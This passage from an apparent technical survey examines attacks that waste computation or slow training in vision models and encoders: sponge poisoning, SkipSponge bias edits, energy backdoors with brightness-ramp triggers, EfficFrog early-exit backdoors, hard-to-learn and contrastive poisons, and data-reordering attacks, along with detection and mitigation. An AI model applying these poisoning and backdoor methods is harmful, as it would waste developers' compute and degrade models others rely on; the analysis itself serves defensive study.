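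As Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe it, SkipSponge picks layers followed by ReLU and changes their biases step by step, checking accuracy along the way and keeping the values that best balance extra activity against lost accuracy. The attacker needs the finished weights and some data for the checks, but not the training program. The attack's targets were convolutional networks and image generators. The survey's comparison of attacks leaves SkipSponge out, so it offers no independent estimate of the added energy.

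### Extra energy only when a trigger is present

Sponge poisoning and SkipSponge make the encoder use more resources on every input. This makes them easier to notice than a backdoor, which increases resource use only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, built such a backdoor for chips that skip zeros. The trigger is a faint brightness ramp laid over the picture. The attacker adds it to less than 5% of the training pictures and trains in two phases:

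1. The attacker labels the triggered pictures as an extra class, so that the network learns to tell them apart. The loss rewards non-zero activations on these pictures and penalises them on ordinary ones.
2. The attacker removes the extra class, restores the true labels and trains further, so that the network also classifies triggered pictures correctly.

The attacker therefore controls the data, the labels and the loss. The table gives energy ratios and accuracy for an untouched network and a backdoored one.

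| Network and pictures | Energy ratio: untouched | Backdoored, ordinary picture | Backdoored, with trigger | Accuracy in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 86.3% | 87.3% | 94%, 94%, 93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 86.8% | 87.8% | 89.0% | 73%, 68%, 66% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 94%, 93%, 92% |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 80.7% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 73%, 69%, 61% |

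Adding the trigger raises energy use by only 1.1–1.4%. In the last row, the backdoor adds more energy to ordinary pictures than the trigger adds on top, so most of the extra energy is used even without the trigger. Nearly flat pictures raise the ratio of an untouched ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 88.5%, more than the trigger does, and require no access to training. The backdoor's main advantage is that triggered pictures still look natural.

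### Backdoors in networks with early exits

A backdoor can waste much more computation in a network that normally stops early. EfficFrog, from *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), targets image classifiers with several exits. It first searches a clean network for one small pattern that makes the exits' predictions as uncertain as possible on any picture. It then retrains every exit to predict the correct class on ordinary pictures, and every exit except the last to give all classes the same probability on pictures with the pattern. Earlier exits get more weight, because later ones never run if the network stops before them.

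Chen and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and reported more than threefold "performance degradation". If that means three times the computation, the network must normally skip at least two thirds of its work.

EfficFrog's threat model assumes that the attacker can manipulate the entire training process, although the paper emphasises that the attack poisons only a small percentage of the training data, and the survey classes it as an attack with partial control. The attacker needs this access to the training process because nobody can attach the label "equal probability for every class" to an uploaded picture.

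An attacker who can only alter the data might still achieve a similar effect by giving many triggered pictures random labels. Ordinary training would then push the exits towards equal probabilities, but it would do the same to the final answer, making the attack easier to spot. This method can't be used in unlabelled pre-training because there are no labels to randomise.

Huang and colleagues (2024) built a similar backdoor with a preset trigger, such as a small patch or simulated rain. According to a survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, the attack adds a loss term that maximises entropy at the exits, so the attacker must control the loss as well as the triggered data. They class this as full control and list tests on images from CIFAR-100, GTSRB and STL-10.

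| Attack | What the attacker must control | Inputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge poisoning | The loss for some training samples or updates | All |
| SkipSponge | The finished weights | All |
| Energy backdoor | Data, labels and loss | Mainly those with the trigger |
| EfficFrog | The training process, including exit targets | Those with the trigger |
| Huang and colleagues | The loss at the exits and the triggered data | Those with the trigger |

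### Would the attack work on a public encoder?

None of these experiments used a self-supervised encoder, one trained on unlabelled data. The survey lists six training-stage attacks, all against convolutional networks or image generators.

Sponge poisoning should in principle work on pre-trained encoders too. Its extra loss term counts nonzero activations and doesn't use class labels, so whoever pre-trains an encoder could subtract it from a contrastive loss. Like the inference-time attacks that reduce the number of zero activations, it would mainly affect ReLU encoders running on hardware that skips zeros.

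Like DeepSloth, EfficFrog needs class predictions at the exits, so it doesn't suit an encoder that returns only vectors. Encoders with token pruning seem more vulnerable. For example, someone who can edit the weights of an A-ViT encoder might lower the halting scores so that tokens stay until the last layer. No attack described here does this, but the extra work would be ordinary computation that better chips couldn't remove.

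### Fine-tuning, pruning and conversion

If a customer freezes the encoder and trains a linear layer on top, the encoder's weights don't change, so all the extra computation caused by the poisoning remains.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder might reduce the effect, but ordinary losses contain nothing that pushes activations towards zero. The repair by Cinà and colleagues worked because its loss included such a penalty, so their results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning would help. They also trained small classifiers, and a repair that takes as long as the original training would take far more compute for a large encoder. Whether a short run with the same penalty would be enough is an open question.

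Pruning here means permanently removing weights or neurons, not tokens. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) pruned networks that recognise human activities from motion sensors. They poisoned 10% or 100% of the training samples, then removed 10–50% of the weights or neurons. Energy use and running time fell for both clean and poisoned networks. Removing 10% of the neurons was enough to reduce them while keeping accuracy about the same, but removing more lowered accuracy. Removing individual weights preserved accuracy better.

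This is weak evidence that pruning undoes the attack. Pruning also reduced the energy use of clean networks, so a pruned poisoned network should be compared with an equally pruned clean one. Hasan and colleagues measured energy on a desktop PC with an ordinary graphics card, and some readings were so small that the software recorded zero. Scattered zeros save little energy on such a card, so it's unclear why weight pruning or sponge poisoning should have changed the readings much.

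A better argument for removing whole neurons is that a removed neuron can't produce a non-zero value. Neuron pruning therefore lowers the most computation the network can need, however the attacker trained it. Setting individual weights to zero doesn't do this, because a neuron can still produce a non-zero value through its remaining weights.

Saving a poisoned encoder in another file format doesn't change its activations if the weights and operations stay the same. Converting the activations to 8-bit numbers might weaken the attack, since sponge poisoning can rely on nonzero activations small enough to round to zero. An attacker who expected this could train the encoder to produce larger activations.

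Adding exits to a network can also activate a hidden attack. *Mind Your Heart* (2022) presents a backdoor in a network's early layers that stays hidden at release and takes effect once the network has several exits. It causes wrong answers rather than extra computation, but a customer who adds exits to a downloaded encoder should still measure the converted version, because a test of the original may miss such a backdoor.

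### Would a buyer notice?

Accuracy tests would usually miss sponge poisoning, and so would a standard operation count, because it includes multiplications by zero. To detect it, the buyer has to count non-zero activations or measure energy use on the kind of chip that will run the encoder.

Even then, the buyer needs something to compare the result with. The clean classifiers of Cinà and colleagues had energy ratios from 63% to 77%, depending on the network and the pictures, so a ratio of 80% would be weak evidence of poisoning. An attacker who knows the buyer's energy limit can also lower $\lambda$ to stay under it. But if the model is a common public design, the buyer can run the same pictures through a copy from a source they trust. The difference will be obvious if the suspect copy has ReLU layers in which nearly every value is non-zero and the trusted copy doesn't.

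If two files are supposed to be identical, comparing their checksums (short codes computed from each file's contents) is enough to detect tampering, because any edit to the biases changes the checksum. This doesn't detect poisoning by the encoder's original provider.

Triggered attacks are harder to find before deployment because a normal test set doesn't contain the trigger. EfficFrog is designed to keep both accuracy and computation close to normal on ordinary pictures. The buyer would see the extra computation only once triggered inputs arrived, and only by measuring each input separately, since a few triggered inputs hardly change the average.

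## How could poisoned data slow pre-training?

Jia and colleagues suggested that someone who can only upload data to the web might still lengthen pre-training. The cost to the developer depends on how many extra training steps the poisoned data makes necessary and whether the developer runs them.

### Slower convergence and the stopping rule

Training converges more slowly if it needs more steps to reach the same quality, such as a given accuracy on a standard test. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) treats extra training time as an attack on availability and lost accuracy as an attack on integrity. The same poisoned data can cause either, depending on the rule for when training stops.

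Suppose a developer plans a run of 100,000 steps, and poisoned data makes the encoder need 20% more steps to reach any given quality. If the developer trains for a fixed number of steps, the run still ends after 100,000, so the amplification factor is 1, but the encoder is only about as good as a clean one after 83,000 steps. If the developer trains to a target quality that a clean encoder would reach in 100,000 steps, the run takes 120,000 steps, a factor of 1.2. If the poison also lowers the best quality the encoder can reach, the run may never hit its target and will continue until someone stops it.

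Ordinary label errors can both slow training and lower final accuracy. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The classifier took 65 epochs to reach 40% accuracy with clean labels and 79 epochs, 1.2 times as many, when 10% of the labels were noisy. The clean run finished at 54% and the noisy one at 50%, so a developer who needed 52.5% would probably not have reached it with the noisy labels.

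Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, gradually over a run. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) explain in *No Train No Gain* that models tend to reach their best quality only once the rate has fully decayed, so the developer has to fix the length of the run in advance. If the finished encoder is disappointing, a few more steps at a tiny learning rate will hardly help, but the developer can raise the rate and lower it again, or start over. A complete second run doubles the training cost, even if the poison added only a few percent to the steps needed.

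CLIP appears to have been trained on a fixed number of examples. *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP saw 13 billion training examples, or about 32 passes through its 400 million pairs. It lists 40 billion for SigLIP, a later pair of encoders from Google. These round totals suggest that the developers chose the length in advance, but don't rule out a quality target. The evidence is clearer for the smaller experiments in *VL-JEPA* (2025), which presents a more recent vision-language embedding model. Each ran for 10,000 steps with batches of 512, or about 5 million samples. Slower convergence in a fixed-length run would produce a worse model at the same cost.

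### Gradient noise

At each step, the training program computes how every sample in the batch would change the weights and averages the results. This average, the batch gradient, differs from the average over the whole dataset because the batch is only a sample. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measure the problem with the gradient noise scale:

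$$N = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

Here $G$ is the average gradient over all the data, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of single-sample gradients. Averaging over $B$ samples divides the variance by $B$, so when $B = N$, the noise in a batch gradient is as large as the signal.

McCandlish and colleagues relate the number of steps $S$ and the number of examples $E$ that a run needs to reach a given quality:

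$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right) = 1$$

$S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps that would do, with an enormous batch, and $E_{\min}$ is the fewest examples, with a tiny one. A run with a constant batch size uses $E = BS$ examples, and the theory predicts that $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$ roughly equals $N$. Substituting both gives

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{N}{B}\right)$$

McCandlish and colleagues don't discuss poisoning, but their formula allows a rough estimate. The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Let a share $p$ of the samples be poison whose gradients average zero and have $v$ times the normal variance. The average gradient shrinks to $(1-p)G$, and the noise scale becomes, apart from a negligible term,

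$$N' \approx N\,\frac{1-p+pv}{(1-p)^2}$$

| Poison (1% of samples) | Noise scale | Extra steps if $B = N/10$ | Extra steps if $B = 10N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero gradient ($v = 0$) | up 1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Zero average, 100 times the variance ($v = 100$) | about doubles | 94% | 9% |

Samples with no gradient take up places in the batch without contributing to the update. Samples with 100 times the variance have gradients about ten times as long as usual, in directions that cancel over the whole dataset but not fully within a batch. A large batch averages out most of this noise, which is why the same poison adds only 9% to the number of steps in the last column.

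It's unclear which column describes a real encoder. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, McCandlish and colleagues measured noise scales from 2,000 to 100,000 during the main part of training. With a batch of 16,384, the high-variance poison would add about 11% to the number of steps at a noise scale of 2,000 and about 89% at 100,000. The noise scale usually grows during training, so the poison would add most of its extra steps late in the run.

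The formula also assumes that the developer uses the best learning rate for the noisier data. A developer who doesn't know about the poison would keep the best rate for clean data, which is nearly twice the best rate for the poisoned data when $B = N/10$. By the same approximation, each step would then make about 8% of its normal progress instead of 52%. Optimizers that shrink their updates when gradients grow would recover much of the difference.

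These numbers are only a guide for contrastive learning. McCandlish and colleagues tested classifiers, generative models and game-playing agents, and found that the noise scale predicts the useful batch size only to within an order of magnitude. They also assume that samples contribute independently to the gradient. Contrastive losses break that assumption because a poisoned sample also changes the gradients of the clean samples in its batch.

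### Mismatched image-text pairs

An attacker could upload a photograph of a dog with the caption "The parcel never arrived". CLIP's training would then pull the vectors for the photograph and the caption together. The strength of this pull follows from the contrastive loss. If $q$ is the fraction inside the logarithm, meaning the matching pair's share of the total, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}} = -\frac{1-q}{\tau}$$

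A pair that the encoder already matches well might have a $q$ of 0.9 and a pull of $0.1/\tau$. A nonsensical pair has a $q$ near zero and a pull of nearly $1/\tau$, ten times as strong. If the two pairs are otherwise alike, this tenfold difference produces the hundredfold variance in the example above. But early in training, almost every pair has a low $q$, so poisoned pairs pull only slightly harder than clean ones. The pull can't exceed $1/\tau$, which limits how much any one pair can disturb the similarity scores.

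The effect also depends on how the attacker chooses captions. Random captions produce training updates in many directions, and much of their effect cancels over time. If the attacker always captions dogs as cats, the updates add up and the encoder learns the wrong association, which is poisoning in the usual sense rather than a slowdown.

Evans and colleagues provide some evidence on mismatches that occur naturally. They trained models on WebLI, a web collection of image-text pairs, with and without a filter that removes poorly matched pairs. After 4 billion examples, accuracy on ImageNet was 73.6% with the filter and 69.4% without it. A score for matching pictures to captions also fell, from 52.5 to 49.5. Training length was fixed, so the mismatched pairs lowered quality without adding steps. The comparison doesn't show how many extra steps would have closed the gap, and the filter may remove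 far more pairs than an attacker could add.

### Near-duplicates treated as non-matching

Contrastive training treats other items in the batch as non-matching even if they show the same thing. If one picture appears twice in a SimCLR batch, each of its four variants has three lookalikes, one treated as a match and two as non-matches. The encoder can't tell the three apart, so the average loss for these variants can't fall below $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

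At that point the match pulls with a strength of 2/3, and the other two lookalikes each push with a strength of 1/3. If the encoder gives all of them the same vector, the forces cancel and the copies only waste space. If the vectors differ a little, some noise remains. Slightly altered copies could do more harm, because the encoder can lower its loss by learning to detect the alterations, such as a faint watermark, and that ability may be useless for anything else.

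The copies have to land in the same batch, though. If an attacker hid 1,000 copies among 400 million pictures and each batch held 32,768 pictures, only about one batch in 300 would contain two or more copies. With 10,000 copies, about one batch in five would.

Removing ordinary near-duplicates shortens training. Evans and colleagues list a model that saw 12.8 billion examples from LAION-440M, a filtered set of web pairs, and reached 64.1% on ImageNet. With SemDeDup, a method that removes near-duplicates, a model needed 8.8 billion examples to reach 64.3%. The duplicates therefore seem to have lengthened training by about 45%, probably in large part because the encoder learns less from a picture each time it sees it again. The comparison doesn't separate this effect of repetition from the effect of treating duplicates as non-matching.

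### Samples that trigger loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Developers often respond by returning to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeating the steps since then, so spikes can increase the compute used even in a run with a fixed budget.

Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, studied spikes in CLIP models, using runs of 20,000 steps. They traced the spikes to AdamW, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight updates. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the squared gradient $g$:

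$$u_t = \beta_2 u_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

It then divides the update by $\sqrt{u_t}$, so that weights with small gradients still make progress. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the average changes slowly. If a weight has had tiny gradients for a long time and suddenly gets a large one, $u_t$ is still far too small, which makes the update far too large. The ratio $g_t/\sqrt{u_t}$ is normally around 1 but can reach $1/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, or about 32. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, it can't exceed 10.

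Wortsman and colleagues tracked this ratio in the layer that first processes the image patches. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after the ratio jumped. The probability that a spike would follow a jump that closely by chance was 1%. Learning slowed while the loss recovered. Spikes were more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering $\beta_2$ prevented them, but setting it too low slowed training.

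This mechanism makes steady poisoning a poor way to cause spikes. If 1% of the data is poison, every batch of 16,384 contains about 164 poisoned samples, and the running average adjusts to them. To cause a spike, the attacker needs batches with almost no poison followed by one with a lot. Random shuffling makes that very unlikely. The attacker would have a better chance if the training program read all the files from one website together.

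It's also doubtful that a sample can cause spikes by itself. *COPUS* (2026) describes how Google's developers dealt with roughly 20 spikes while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. They restarted from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data around it. The spike did not return, which suggests that the data contributed. But the same batches caused no spike when the developers started from a different checkpoint, so the spikes also depended on the state of the model.

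Later work on language models supports this view. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next ones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes occurred under several random orders of the data and couldn't be traced to any sample. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem. An attacker who uploads data months before training can't know what state the model will be in when it trains on that data.

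The delay caused by a spike varies widely. In *BioMatrix* (2026), a project on biological sequences and text, the loss recovered within a few steps without intervention, and the spikes did no measurable damage. PaLM's rollbacks repeated about 2,000 steps in total. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a worse case in a language model with 375 billion parameters. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the spikes stopped only after the developers returned to step 196,000, discarding some 3,500 steps. Soon afterwards, the training program restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 because a spike kept appearing about 20 steps later. There is no sign of an attacker in any of these runs.

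Developers can also avoid spikes by training more cautiously. In the chemistry project, a much lower learning rate prevented the spikes but slowed convergence and left the model with a higher final loss. An attacker could therefore slow the whole run by causing only a few spikes, if the developer responded by lowering the learning rate.

### Speed-ups from choosing good data

If careful data selection makes training much faster, bad data might seem able to make it much slower. Mindermann and colleagues achieved one of the largest speed-ups with RHO-LOSS, which works as follows:

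1. It draws ten times as many samples as the batch needs.
2. It computes the loss of each under the current model and subtracts the loss under a small model trained on separate data.
3. It trains on the tenth with the largest differences.

A large difference between the two losses means the current model hasn't learned the sample yet, but other data make it predictable. Mislabelled samples have a high loss under both models, so they score low. On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web pictures of clothes with many wrong labels, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps than random selection. In one comparison that included the computation used for scoring, it reduced total computation by a factor of only 2.7.

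JEST, a method from Evans and colleagues, applies a similar score to image-text pairs but selects groups of pairs that are useful to train on together. Its reference model learns from a small, carefully filtered dataset. JEST matched SigLIP with up to 13 times fewer steps, and a variant used about 10 times less computation.

An attacker can't simply reverse these results, because the developer who runs JEST or RHO-LOSS chooses every sample in every batch, while an attacker might supply 1% of the data. If a share $f$ of the samples is useless and the rest are unaffected, training takes $1/(1-f)$ times as many steps. Making 1% of the data useless therefore adds about 1% more steps. For a tenfold slowdown, 90% of the data would have to be useless, so an attacker would have to add 3.6 billion useless pairs to CLIP's 400 million.

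The selection methods also use information that the attacker lacks. They measure the model's current loss and change their choices as it learns, while uploaded data stays the same. Part of JEST's gain comes from steering training towards data like its filtered reference set, and adding junk to a dataset doesn't reverse that kind of gain. Evans and colleagues gained 2.7% with a strictly filtered reference set, but only 0.3% with a loosely filtered one.

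Even the speed-ups don't always hold. When Kaddour and colleagues pre-trained a BERT-like encoder for 24 hours, RHO-LOSS gave no benefit over random selection. The average score on a set of language tasks was 77.8 with RHO-LOSS and 78.3 with random selection. Their paper, *No Train No Gain*, also explains that a baseline looks slower than it is if researchers test it before its learning rate has fully decayed. The value of a sample also depends on the length of the run. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports that training CLIP models only on likely clean pairs helps at first but hurts in longer runs, where more varied data is better.

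An attacker could slow training by more than the $1/(1-f)$ rule predicts, because the rule covers only useless samples. In the noise example, 1% of the data nearly doubled the number of steps by disturbing what the encoder learned from the other 99%. Ordinary label errors also exceeded the prediction. Making 10% of the CIFAR-100 labels noisy lengthened training by 22%, about twice the 11% that useless samples alone would explain.

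## Has slower training been demonstrated, and with how much poison?

Researchers have slowed training with poisoned data, but only in small image classifiers that learn from labelled pictures. Chen and Li (2023), in *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning*, replaced 2–18% of the training pictures with altered ones, and most runs then took longer, often by 10–40%. Much of that increase would be expected if the altered pictures had taught the classifier nothing. Attacks on contrastive learning usually alter every picture and aim to ruin the encoder rather than slow its training. An outsider who uploads data to the web can probably poison only a tiny fraction of a large dataset.

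### Pictures that are hard to learn

Chen and Li consider a small company that gets a dataset from a third party and pays a cloud service to train a classifier on it. The attacker alters part of the dataset before training and has no access to the training program. A network usually assigns a high probability to the correct class when a picture is easy. Chen and Li reason that a picture with nearly equal probabilities for all classes must be hard to learn from, so a dataset with many such pictures should take more epochs to train on.

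To make them, the attacker trains a surrogate classifier $F$ and looks for a small change $p$ to a picture $x$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+p),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

where $\tilde{y}$ gives the correct class a probability of 15% and each of the other nine about 9%. This is close to DeepSloth's method, except that the correct class stays slightly ahead. The attacker keeps only the altered pictures that the surrogate still classifies correctly. The labels don't change, so someone who checked the dataset would still see a truck labelled as a truck.

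Chen and Li tried two versions. In one, the attacker trained the surrogate on 80% of the pictures and altered pictures from the remaining 20%. In the other, the attacker trained the surrogate on all the pictures and altered pictures from the same set, and $\tilde{y}$ gave the correct class 20%. The surrogate was always a ResNet-50. The victim trained either a ResNet-50 or a different network, such as ResNet-18 or VGG-13. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs.

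The victim stopped training either when the network had gone 40 or 60 epochs without improving by a set minimum (early stopping) or when accuracy reached a target. The targets ranged from 86% to 93% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 94% on SVHN. The table averages the results over networks, targets and both versions of the attack. The last column applies the $1/(1-f)$ rule for useless data.

| Poisoned share | Extra epochs, early stopping (both datasets) | Extra epochs, target accuracy (CIFAR-10) | Expected if the pictures were merely useless |
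|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% | 11% |
| 18% | 28% | 24% | 22% |

Final accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With 18% poison and early stopping, for example, the first version of the attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 94.5%. Chen and Li counted epochs and didn't measure time or energy, but each poisoned picture replaced a clean one, so an epoch took as much computation as before.

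### How much of the delay comes from the poison?

When training ran until it reached a target accuracy, poisoning 10% or 18% of the pictures lengthened it about as much as the same share of useless pictures would have. Chen and Li didn't run a control in which the same pictures were replaced with blank ones or left out. Without that control, their results don't show that searching for hard pictures slowed training any more than using useless ones would have.

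The poison may not explain the 2% results, which look more impressive, especially under early stopping. There, altering 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures seems to have slowed training almost as much as altering 9,000, and an effect that barely grows with nine times as much poison may have another cause. If one clean run happened to stop early, every poisoned run compared with it would look slow. The tables give a single figure for each setting, with no range of error, so it's hard to rule this out. Chen and Li describe some early-stopping results as unstable, and in a few settings the poisoned network finished sooner than the clean one.

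The abstract's headline increase of up to 88% shows how sensitive the results are to the clean run. It matches one CIFAR-10 result, for a ResNet-50 with a target accuracy of 89% and 18% poison. The percentages for that network are consistent with a clean run that first reached 87%, 88% and 89% all in epoch 16, and 90% in epoch 26. The clean run therefore seems to have had one unusually good epoch, which inflates the increase at 89%, a target the poisoned run took 30 epochs to reach. At a target of 93%, the same poison added 22%, or about 22 epochs to the clean run's 101. For networks other than the surrogate's, the largest increase on CIFAR-10 was 68%.

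The increases were much larger on SVHN, but only when the target was close to the best accuracy the clean network could reach. The table shows results with 18% poison. Each cell in the last two columns gives one figure per version of the attack.

| Network | Clean final accuracy | Change in epochs to reach 93% | Change in epochs to reach 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.2% | +38%, +38% | −4%, −11% |
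| Smaller ResNet | 94.4% | −5%, −5% | +857%, +974% |
| VGG | 94.4% | 0%, +20% | +80%, +302% |

The smaller ResNet reached 93% accuracy slightly sooner with the poison than without it, but took about ten times as many epochs to reach 94%. The poison more likely lowered the network's best accuracy by a few tenths of a point than made every training step less useful, since less useful steps should have delayed both targets. The network would then have stayed just below 94% until a random fluctuation raised its accuracy to the target. With early stopping and the same amount of poison, the smaller ResNet finished at 94.2% and 93.9% under the two versions, which fits this explanation.

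A tenfold increase is still expensive for a developer who insists on reaching 94%, but most developers would stop a run that had made no visible progress for a hundred epochs.

Preparing the attack also takes a lot of computation. Altering up to 10,000 pictures with up to 200 gradient steps each takes about as many forward and backward passes as 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the attacker has to train the surrogate first. A 24% increase on a run of about 100 epochs wastes only about 24 epochs. The attacker would therefore use more computation than the attack wastes, unless several victims trained on the same dataset.

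### Would the same poison slow an encoder?

The method depends on class labels both when the attacker uses a classifier's probabilities to decide which pictures are hard and when the victim trains. Contrastive pre-training uses neither labels nor a classifier, and a picture that is hard to classify may be as easy as any other to match with a cropped version of itself.

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, tested a different poison: faint noise that lets a network predict a picture's label without using its content. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this noise cut accuracy from 93.8% to 14.7%. When they pre-trained with SimCLR on the same noisy pictures and then added a linear classifier, accuracy fell by only 0.2%. This noise has a different purpose from Chen and Li's, so the result isn't direct evidence about a slowdown. It is still a reason for doubt, because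 it shows that a poison that severely damages supervised training can be almost harmless to a contrastive encoder.

### Slowing training by reordering clean data

An attacker can also delay training without adding or changing a single picture. In their work on data ordering, Shumailov and colleagues changed only the order in which a training program received its data. To see why order matters, let $L_j$ be the loss on batch $j$ and $\eta$ the learning rate. After one epoch of $N$ batches, starting from weights $\theta_1$, the new weights are approximately

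$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla\nabla L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1)$$

The first sum is the same in any batch order, but the second depends on which batches came earlier, because each update changes the weights used to compute the next one. Random shuffling normally keeps the second sum from pushing training consistently in a bad direction, and the attacker removes this randomness.

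The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's network. During the first epoch, the attack code copies the data as it passes through and trains a small surrogate on it. It then ranks the pictures or batches by the surrogate's loss and delivers them in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest.

To test for a delay, Shumailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using random data order in every epoch except epoch 10. Sorting the batches from low to high loss in that epoch left accuracy about 3% lower at epoch 100. Batches that each contained images of only one class did the most damage. The effects lasted more than 90 epochs, but training ended at epoch 100, so the number of extra epochs needed to catch up is unknown, and the amplification factor can't be calculated without it.

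Reordering the data throughout training lowered accuracy as well as delaying training. When the attacker rearranged whole batches, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell from about 90% to 78–80%. When the attacker moved pictures between batches, accuracy never exceeded about 31%, a level it reached in the first epoch, before the attack had started.

This attack assumes that the attacker controls the shuffling or a component that handles the data afterwards. Chen and Li overlook this assumption when they dismiss the attack as impractical because most training programs shuffle their data by default. Drawing new batches every epoch does help. With this precaution, rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 percentage points, but moving images between batches remained very harmful.

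The main obstacle for an attacker is getting access. Shumailov and colleagues list places where the attack code could sit, including the operating system, the disk, the storage manager and the software that selects or preloads the data. These are all inside the developer's or a supplier's systems, so someone who only uploads pictures to the web can't reach them.

Control over the order of training data might be even more powerful in contrastive pre-training than in training classifiers, since each item's loss depends on the rest of the batch. An insider could group near-duplicates into the same batches, or deliver unusual samples all at once to provoke a loss spike. Shumailov and colleagues tested only image and news-article classifiers, so neither idea has experimental support yet.

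### Poisons made for contrastive learning

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, built a poison that works on contrastive encoders. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset, such as a hospital with X-rays, publish it without letting others train useful models on it. The owner can therefore alter every picture, and by default He and colleagues did, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

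They chose the noise $\delta$ and a surrogate encoder $f$ together, to make the contrastive loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{f,\;\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}(f;\,x+\delta(x))\big]$$

The attack harms the encoder by reducing its training loss. The noise survives the cropping and colour changes that produce the two variants of each picture, so an encoder can match the variants by their noise and ignore what the picture shows. It then does badly on clean pictures, which lack the noise.

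With every CIFAR-10 picture poisoned, accuracy under SimCLR fell from 91.8% to 44.9%. MoCo and BYOL, two contrastive methods that compare the encoder with a slowly updated copy of itself, held up somewhat better, at 55.1% and 56.9% under the strongest attack on each. He and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pictures, and compared the results with training on the clean remainder alone:

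| Share poisoned | Accuracy with the poison | Accuracy on the clean remainder alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| 5% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

Chen and Li's experiment lacks this control. When the poison covers most of the dataset, it does more harm than discarding the pictures would. At 20% or less, the harm is nearly the same. The two-point loss in the 5% row probably arises because the 91.8% for clean data comes from a slightly different training set-up, since leaving out 5% of the pictures seems to cause the same loss.

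Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, produced this kind of poison much faster by computing the noise with an ordinary classifier trained on pictures with the strong cropping and colour changes that contrastive learning uses. Poisoning CIFAR-10 took 2.2 to 2.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for the attack by He and colleagues. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger pictures, the poison cut accuracy under SimCLR from 61.8% to 5.2%.

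That last figure overstates the damage to an encoder that other people will reuse, because Wang and colleagues trained the final linear classifier, as well as the encoder, on poisoned pictures. A customer who downloads a poisoned encoder would normally train the classifier on clean pictures, as He and colleagues did.

Even at the faster speed, the method doesn't scale easily to web datasets. At 2.7 hours for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, altering the 400 million in CLIP's dataset would take one graphics card about two and a half years, and web pictures are far larger than CIFAR-10's, which measure 32 by 32 pixels. Access is the harder problem, because nobody outside the developer's company could alter all 400 million.

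### Poison that makes the loss fall faster

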